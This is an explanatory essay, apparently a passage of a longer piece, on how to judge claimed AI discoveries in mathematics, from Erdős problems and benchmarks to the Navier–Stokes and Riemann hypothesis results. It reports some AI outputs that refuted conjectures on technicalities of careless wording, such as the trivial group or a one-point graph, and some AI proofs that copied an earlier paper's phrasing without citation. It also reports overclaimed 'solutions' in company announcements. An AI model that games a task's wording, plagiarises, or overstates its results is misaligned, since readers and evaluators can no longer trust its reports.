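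In science, the equivalent is to collect forecasts before releasing a result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed this in *Predict science to improve science* (2019). Forecasts would show how far a result departs from what specialists expected, and would make it harder to dismiss the result afterwards as something everybody already knew. They would also help null results get credit, because finding no effect is interesting if most experts predicted one.

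DellaVigna and Pope ran an experiment on what makes people work harder at a dull task, and asked 208 academics to predict how 15 incentives would perform. The average of the academics' forecasts came close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citation counts did not predict who would be accurate. Someone judging an AI discovery would therefore probably learn more by asking a couple of dozen specialists to predict the result in advance than from one famous expert quoted in the announcement.

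This would be easy to do for an AI result. Before the announcement, a neutral person could send specialists the question and the background, and ask what the answer probably is, how long a good colleague would need to find it and how much it would matter. The wording needs care, since asking whether single-minus amplitudes are *always* zero would make any physicist suspicious. One way round this, based on Lunney and Johnson's third group, is to hide the real answer among plausible false ones. The options would need to appear in random order, since 90% of that group called the first option on the list obvious and only 6% the last.

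4gravitons' list of hard calculations had a similar effect. Once Anthropic's researchers had solved one of them, it would have been easy to conclude that the problem had never been hard, but the post showed that a specialist had expected otherwise. (Mathematicians have begun to rate open problems in advance too.)

Forecasts measure surprise, which is closer to novelty than to significance, and a surprising result is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose that an experiment confirms 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If specialists had given a hypothesis a 50% chance, a positive result raises this to about 95%. If they had given it 5%, the same result raises it only to

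(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

So the results that forecasts mark as most impressive are also the ones that most need an outside check.

### Who can be an inventor

Patent law also limits who can be named as an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed US patent applications for a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human, because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual". It did not decide whether inventions people make with an AI system's help can be patented. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and the UK's Supreme Court ruled against Thaler later that year.

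In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) said that a person who had worked with AI could be an inventor by meeting the Pannu factors, a test that courts use for joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, that contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knew. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It had concluded that the test didn't apply because AI systems can't be inventors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025). The factors now apply only among human co-inventors, as Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains.

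The replacement, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI as a tool and applies the ordinary standard for inventorship, conception, which means that a person formed a definite idea of the complete invention in their own mind. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, attribute the revision to a change of administration and think the law is unchanged, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. But they expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. If a foreign application names an AI system as an inventor, the American application based on it must leave the system out, according to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025).

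The standard is awkward for inventions in which AI has done the most. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model returns a structure that works. The chemist wanted such a molecule but had no definite idea of it until the output appeared. Lawyers advise applicants, for example in Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, to make sure that at least one person conceived every feature they claim. If nobody did, on a strict reading there is no inventor to name and no valid patent.

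This gives companies a reason to play down the AI's contribution in a patent application, while their marketing departments have a reason to emphasize it. Inventors sign their applications under oath, so the application may well be more careful than the marketing. But examiners normally accept the inventors named, and the form has no place to state the AI's share of the work, so an application doesn't show whether AI did 10% of it or 90%.

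A more useful habit in patent practice is to divide an invention into numbered claims and ask who conceived each one. We can do the same for a discovery, even one that nobody could patent, like the gluon formula. The physicists would get credit for the loophole and GPT-5.2 Pro for the general formula. Credit for the proof would be harder to assign, because OpenAI hasn't released the prompt. In a patent dispute, a court could order the company to produce it.

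## The Erdős problems and lists of open questions

Hindsight distorts our judgment of a discovery less when someone wrote down the question before anyone knew the answer. Mathematics has many such questions, because mathematicians publish the ones they can't answer. If an AI system settles a question from 1946, its makers can't have invented the question to fit the answer, and the decades it stayed open are some evidence that it was hard.

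The best-known source of open questions is Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He travelled constantly, posed problems wherever he went and often offered cash for a solution, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website in 2023, at first for his own use. In 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

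### What "open" means on a list

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, who had taken leave from a university to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", but in October Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes his post, which has since been deleted.

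Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet. This understates the search's value, since Bloom had missed these papers in more than two years of working on the list, though the search produced no new discoveries.

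Two months later the same thing happened on a smaller scale. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had got from a language model. They believed it was the first time a model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind gave a rough idea of how often problems marked open have already been solved. It ran a system on 700 such problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Claiming a new solution would therefore have been wrong for nine of the 13 problems it resolved.

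One old paper can refute a claim of novelty, but a search that finds nothing only makes the claim more likely. Language models have made these searches much better. If a problem is still marked open after several models have searched for a solution, the label is stronger evidence that no solution has been published than it was in early 2025.

### Neglected problems and unreported failures

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public log of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers that contained the solutions. In January 2026 Tao described a trade-off in the rest between how difficult a solution was and how much of it AI had done. The solutions that AI had produced entirely alone were short and mostly used a standard technique,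 and many turned out to be very similar to results already in the literature. The difficult solutions were mainly human work, with AI helping on code, calculations and references.

Barreto and Price's next attempt, on Problem 728, held up. GPT-5.2 Pro found the solution in early January, and nobody could find an earlier one. But the two had learned that the model made little progress when told that the answer was unknown, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. A reader who sees only the finished proof would not know about this modest human contribution.

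Bloom used to criticise his list as a yardstick for AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), he explains that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them, and that the solutions were simple variations on well-known methods. A problem's age is therefore a weak sign of its difficulty unless skilled people had been trying to solve it, as with long-felt need in patent law.

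The other difficulty is that people mostly hear about successes. Tao estimated at the time that AI tools solved only 1 or 2% of the Erdős problems that people gave them, mostly easier ones. With 652 problems open, the owner of a model that solves 1% still has six or seven results to announce. One project, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, also logs failures, and labels answers "technicality" if they address the wording of a problem but not its intention.

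Tao made the point more formally in his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He restated the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template in which *some* tools, at *some* expense, with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* tasks in *some* fields at *some* success rate. He said most public argument is about how to fill in these blanks. An announcement of a single solved problem usually leaves out several of these details.

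Even a stated success rate needs checking. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that a DeepMind agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously settled.

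### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. Put n points in a plane. How many pairs of them can be exactly distance 1 apart? A line of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives more, at least

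n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs eventually stays below n raised to that power.

The model proved that this is false. For some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works. At that value, n^(1+δ) doesn't exceed the ordinary grid's 2n until n reaches about 3 × 10²¹, but any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture, which was about growth as n increases without limit.

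Nobody yet knows how fast the maximum grows. The best upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984, so the true exponent could be anywhere from 1.014 to about 1.333. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that mathematicians had made a lot of progress on Erdős's related question about how many different distances n points must produce, but very little on unit distances despite many papers.

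Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a grid has pairs of points at distance √65 in many directions, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all these distances 1. Numbers with many prime factors of a suitable kind can be written as such sums in more ways, so Erdős kept the same grid and used more and more primes. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and replaced the grid with points from larger and larger number systems. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build the systems it needed, but apparently nobody had expected them to matter for points in a plane.

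The importance of this problem was on record before the model solved it. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer either way. Bloom put it on a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, five weeks before the announcement, partly to show people that not all Erdős problems are trivial.

### What nine mathematicians made of it

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, published a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The paper gives a shorter proof that needs only one prime where the model used several. It also identifies closely related ideas in earlier papers, which the model's write-up had not properly credited. Each of the nine also comments separately, and their comments differ.

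Noga Alon thinks that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had tried the problem, and calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people learned anything new about geometry from it. The solution showed that number theory has much more to contribute than people suspected, but it supplied none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts agreed a proof would have been much richer than a counterexample.

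Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation. To explain his relief, he sketches a way of measuring how hard a proof is. Suppose that k bits of hints are enough for an expert to reconstruct the proof in time t. Then its difficulty is roughly

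2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible hint sequences. "Look for a counterexample" would normally cost one bit. Here it was worth more, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is still fairly short, and much shorter than for the proof that nearly settled the question about different distances.

This would be a useful measure, because it separates the difficulty of a proof from the fame of the problem. But nobody can calculate it yet, and anyone choosing the hints already knows the proof, so hindsight would still affect the result. Jacob Tsimerman, who had himself looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

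Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had started a month earlier and spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent studying the model's, they would have found one. But nobody had any reason to bring them together. The same counterfactual question made credit for the gluon formula hard to settle, though here the people best placed to answer it have said that the model's contribution was largely to look where people had stopped looking. Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who pick a few questions out of curiosity, with AI systems, whose best autonomous results have come from working through entire lists.

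Wood also notes that the result gives no information about the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong. OpenAI's announcement says that it tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but doesn't say how many.

Within weeks, other mathematicians were building on the result, which is better evidence of its significance than any of these opinions. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Their result covers real numbers, but the original question about whole numbers is still open.

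### Four thousand problems and two hundred

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the papers covered about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 234 problems or 6% of those attempted. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest. One of these results shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

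Readers of this release could compare successes with attempts, which was impossible in May. But only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so it is hard to tell how much people steered the model on the rest.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took the opposite approach by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints. They gave these to three GPT models in turn, starting with the cheapest. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. A typical attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71.

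Many of these successes were small. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check were standard examples that a specialist would try first. Some relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another refuted a conjecture with a one-point graph. The mathematicians who wrote the conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. Such an answer technically resolves an open conjecture, and it would also pass a proof checker if the formal statement had copied the careless wording.

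### Rating problems in advance

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asks mathematicians to rate problems before any AI solves them. Its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems has four levels, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines by who would care:

- Moderately Interesting: at least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but it is no priority for a large research programme.
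- Solid Result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved a problem like this.
- Major Advance: the typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
- Breakthrough: the typical mathematician in any field would want to know.

The first problem solved was in the lowest tier. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Barreto and Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time.

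These ratings are matters of opinion, and Bloom, who sits on the editorial board, expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling. But they predate the solutions, so neither hindsight nor a press release can have shaped them. A bigger drawback of the format is that a computer program must be able to check each answer. The answer therefore has to be an object such as a graph or a polynomial, while most open problems ask for a general proof. Epoch also estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

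In September 2026 Epoch and Bloom introduced a second set that avoids this restriction by asking for a formal proof. Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems, choosing only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and that four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

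Further attempts with bigger budgets brought Astra's total to five and the cost to more than $220,000. One of the three extra results was on Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two work, and for n = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a largest number of 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is never less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

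The requirement for a formal proof probably makes the scores too low. The model's proof of the unit-distance result was 18 pages long, and the formal version was 1.2 million lines of code.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conjectures from recent preprints (Jenne and colleagues) | 200 | about 105 | 52% |
| Problems in OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
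| Formal statements of Erdős problems (Chaudhuri) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Bloom's selection, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The models and rules differ from row to row, so the table can't rank the systems. It does show that "AI solved an open problem" means little unless we know which list the problem came from. A model can solve a random conjecture for about a dollar, while each success on Bloom's selection cost about $10,000 even in the cheaper, official run. Solving an open problem is fairly good evidence of novelty if someone has searched the literature well. It is good evidence of significance only if outside mathematicians rated the problem before the attempt and the developer says how many problems it tried.

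### Questions with unpublished answers

First Proof, a project run by four American mathematicians, prevents selective reporting in another way. Contributors supply ten research problems that they have solved but never published, and the organisers report every result. In the informal first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part and nobody graded the answers. OpenAI acknowledged "limited human supervision" of its model, including suggestions to retry promising strategies, according to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Such help was against the rules.

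For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirty specialists graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Contributors had recorded beforehand how new their own argument was and how hard the problem had been. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a score of 70%, because no single system solved all seven.

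In one case the referees admired an approach that differed from the human one. In another, several solutions borrowed phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, which the referees would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission.

The third round took place in October, with five systems and a new penalty for wrong answers. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that estimates its probability of being right as p has an expected score of 2p − 1 from submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. The October scores below come from First Proof (2026) and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

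| System | June | October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which combines several models | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | – | 4 of 10 | – |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Humanize (Kimi K3, an open-weight model) | – | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

The two rounds used different problems and different grading, so the rise from 7 to 9 is only rough evidence of progress. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a June score of six for its own system. The June problems were also ones that the April models had failed to solve, which made them harder for similar systems than randomly chosen problems would have been.

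First Proof measures what a system can do more fairly than any announcement of a solved problem. Like other tests with unpublished answers, it can't identify a new discovery. It also covers only problems with solutions of at most 12 pages, and nobody rates how much the answers matter. The organisers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can pose an interesting conjecture, which they consider at least as important as proving one. In October, referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so even experts reading a correct proof would often have had to work out for themselves which ideas came from earlier papers. Another round will follow in January 2027.

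## Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the Millennium Prize

The Millennium Prize Problems are a much more famous precedent for Epoch AI's ratings of open problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians broadly agree that the problems matter, and the institute has published rules for deciding whether a problem has been solved. Before 2026 only Grigori Perelman had solved one, by proving the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

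### What the rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, set four conditions for a prize:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- The solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.
- The solution answers the questions in the problem's official description.

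The publication requirement and the two-year wait would work well in a forecasting question because anyone can check them. General acceptance would not, because fair-minded people could disagree about when a solution had achieved it. The institute has discretion to decide this, and may consider how many articles and conferences discuss the solution and what awards it has won. If it is satisfied, it can appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. Nobody can submit a solution directly, since the institute expects any plausible one to be "effectively unmissable". Like the Nobel committees, it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

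The Millennium Prize rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it, and the institute may include the people who had those insights in the award. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize, and it can reconsider only two years after new information comes to light.

The only precedent shows that the person who solves a problem need not be the one who explains it. Perelman posted his proof online in very sketchy form and never sent it to a journal. According to Communications of the ACM, the institute paid other mathematicians to work out the details. The two-year wait began only after two pairs of authors published their explanations in 2007. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, and he turned it down.

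### How to break a fluid equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side gives its causes. The term (u·∇)u arises because the fluid carries its own motion along with it, which can concentrate the motion in ever smaller regions. Friction smooths the motion out. The prize problem is to determine whether friction always prevents what mathematicians call blowup, in which the speed becomes infinite at some point in the fluid after a finite time. Blowup cannot happen in a real fluid.

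The official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, accepts either a proof that the equations always have smooth solutions or a proof that they can break down. Smooth means that neither a quantity nor any of its rates of change ever jumps. A proof that smooth solutions always exist has to cover only fluids with no outside force, but a proof of breakdown may include a smooth force. Both proofs could therefore satisfy the description, because the equations might always have smooth solutions without a force and still break down with one.

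Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to use the force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, writes the equation as N(u) = f and explains the method roughly as follows. Start with a gentle flow and the force that produces it. Add a small, localized ripple with a much shorter wavelength, which the existing flow amplifies exponentially but which barely affects that flow in return. If the ripple nearly satisfies

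N(u + ripple) − N(u) ≈ 0

then the force needs only a tiny correction. Shortly before the blowup time, the ripple grows large enough to dominate, and it then amplifies a finer ripple. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time.

Keeping the force smooth is the difficult part. Taking a derivative multiplies the size of a ripple by its frequency, so a ripple in the force with size 10⁻⁹ and frequency 1,000 has a third derivative of about 1 and a fourth of about 1,000. The corrections to the force therefore have to shrink faster than any power of the frequency. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had mostly achieved blowup only with rougher forces. On 7 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that, with a lot of help from AI, they had achieved it with fully smooth forces for three simpler equations, including the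 Euler equation, which is Navier–Stokes without friction. Tao thought their method would very probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI announced that result the next day. According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, and the company had checked the proof in Lean. OpenAI also released a written proof, but a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that it does not correspond to the formal one, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the written argument, which readers need to understand why the theorem is true.

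### The loophole

Most specialists had been working on the problem without a force. They wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, rather than through a force designed to make it do so. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago summed up their objection in Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026). He accepted that OpenAI had answered the institute's question but said the more important one was still open.

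On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup in OpenAI's construction disappears without the force. This strengthened the objection, because refining the same method could not have produced an unforced blowup.

Córdoba defends the use of a force by pointing out that every known fluid is subject to some outside force. But gravity is a simple force, while the proof needs one built in infinitely many stages around the blowup. A better defence is that the official description had allowed a force for 26 years, and anyone could have used one. The result also doesn't look like gaming, because Córdoba, who knew the method better than almost anyone, said that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" that somebody had finished it.

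The institute's rules have a safeguard against technical solutions. If somebody finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, but the problem survives a small rewording, the institute may award a small prize instead of the million dollars. The rules exempt Navier–Stokes and P versus NP from this safeguard because their problem descriptions accept an answer in either direction. The institute could still refuse the prize by deciding that a forced blowup does not "satisfactorily" answer the question, although Fefferman's text makes that hard to argue.

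The question became less pressing on 20 November, when Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, also checked in Lean, that the equations can blow up without any force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their approach, which specialists had expected might work. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that keeps repeating itself on ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In the Navier–Stokes equations, a flow that repeats itself at half the size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, the infinitely many cycles take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 seconds in total, and by then the speed is infinite.

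OpenAI therefore answered the official question first, and ten weeks later Alpöge and Buckmaster answered the one most specialists were asking. A criterion fixed in advance can still have flaws in its wording. One of the best-known mathematicians in the field wrote this one, and it had stood for a quarter of a century.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes

The dispute is over what OpenAI knew when it set its model to work, not how much Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa contributed. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) credited them with developing the approach that Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended.

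According to Howlett, Buckmaster alleged in a statement on 7 September that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and had then used the same method to solve the full problem. The pair had verified some of their results in Lean but had not finished turning them into readable papers. Tao says that outside events forced them to publish early, and that they had called their own first draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics".

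OpenAI denied the allegation. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," said Sébastien Bubeck, one of its mathematicians. He told reporters that the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by a totally different method. He acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, and that the model had produced it over the weekend of 5 and 6 September.

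Similar methods alone don't show that OpenAI copied anything. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their programme, and a model given the official description would find the force mentioned there. But very few people were working with the force, and by Buckmaster's account the news had reached OpenAI before the weekend. The news that this neglected route had just succeeded would have helped a lot, even to someone who had seen none of the pair's work. In the terms Gowers used for the unit-distance proof, it amounts to several bits of hints. Dated prompts and logs could show whether the model received any such hint, and they would be better evidence than either side's recollections.

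The anger spread beyond the people involved. Scientific American reported that 25 Fields medalists had decried the AI "invasion" of their discipline. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) says many mathematicians think that AI companies have ignored the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines published in June. The declaration asks researchers to follow open science principles and to "affirm the humanity of authorship".

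Under the prize rules, the institute could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the award as the source of the crucial insight. A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), imagined them getting the whole prize because the institute can't give it to an AI. That would stretch the rules, which provide for including earlier authors in an award, not for substituting them for the solver. The rules also provide for dividing a prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs", which suggests that the drafters had only humans in mind. If the institute can't establish what OpenAI knew, it may decide not to award the prize.

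Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". It did not name a solver. The institute hoped for "waves of new human understanding" and called its process "deliberately unhurried".

### A weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

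ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s is a complex number. The sum works only if the real part of s is above 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other values. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

This matters because the zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and that wave grows roughly like x^β. If every β is ½, the count stays close to a simple formula. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million there. It implies a similar bound for every larger x.

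The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis: no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI included a proof of it in its mass release of results on 6 October. Specialists had made sense of the proof by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine covered it in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Experts judged the result enormously important and found no new concepts in the proof. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant AI achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Radziwiłł and Dunn, which probably helps explain why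 the experts understood the proof within two weeks.

### Seventeen million lines

Three months before the full proof appeared, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The article is a useful record for anyone who now thinks the proof was bound to come in 2026.

Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, and the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. It covers the original hypothesis and a generalized version for a wider family of functions. Torres reports that Alpöge released no written proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take 34 years. The proof followed months of work in which Alpöge repeatedly guided the model, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

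Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. By 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, had answered all four, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

| Question | How they checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement really say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
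| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, all accepted the proof |

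Two of the extra checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Buzzard's question about the statement matters most, because a carelessly worded statement can have a trivial answer, as some of the randomly chosen conjectures did. Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit his proof, because other people wrote it for the library before the proof existed.

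On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people using AI models had found problems in the argument. People could read Masullo's proof but couldn't be sure it was right, whereas they could be sure Alpöge's proof was right but couldn't read it.

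### Why nobody could explain it

The outline of the proof was clear within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides it into three steps. The first shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below about x^(½ + a tiny amount) on long stretches of the number line, arbitrarily far out. The second uses this bound to rule out zeros with a real part above ½. The third rules out zeros with a real part below ½, because a known symmetry would pair each of them with a zero above ½.

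Simplified numbers illustrate the second step. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of size about x^0.6 to the sums, which is 10¹² at x = 10²⁰. If the sums are bounded by x^0.51, they can't exceed about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ there, but the wave would be about 60 times as large.

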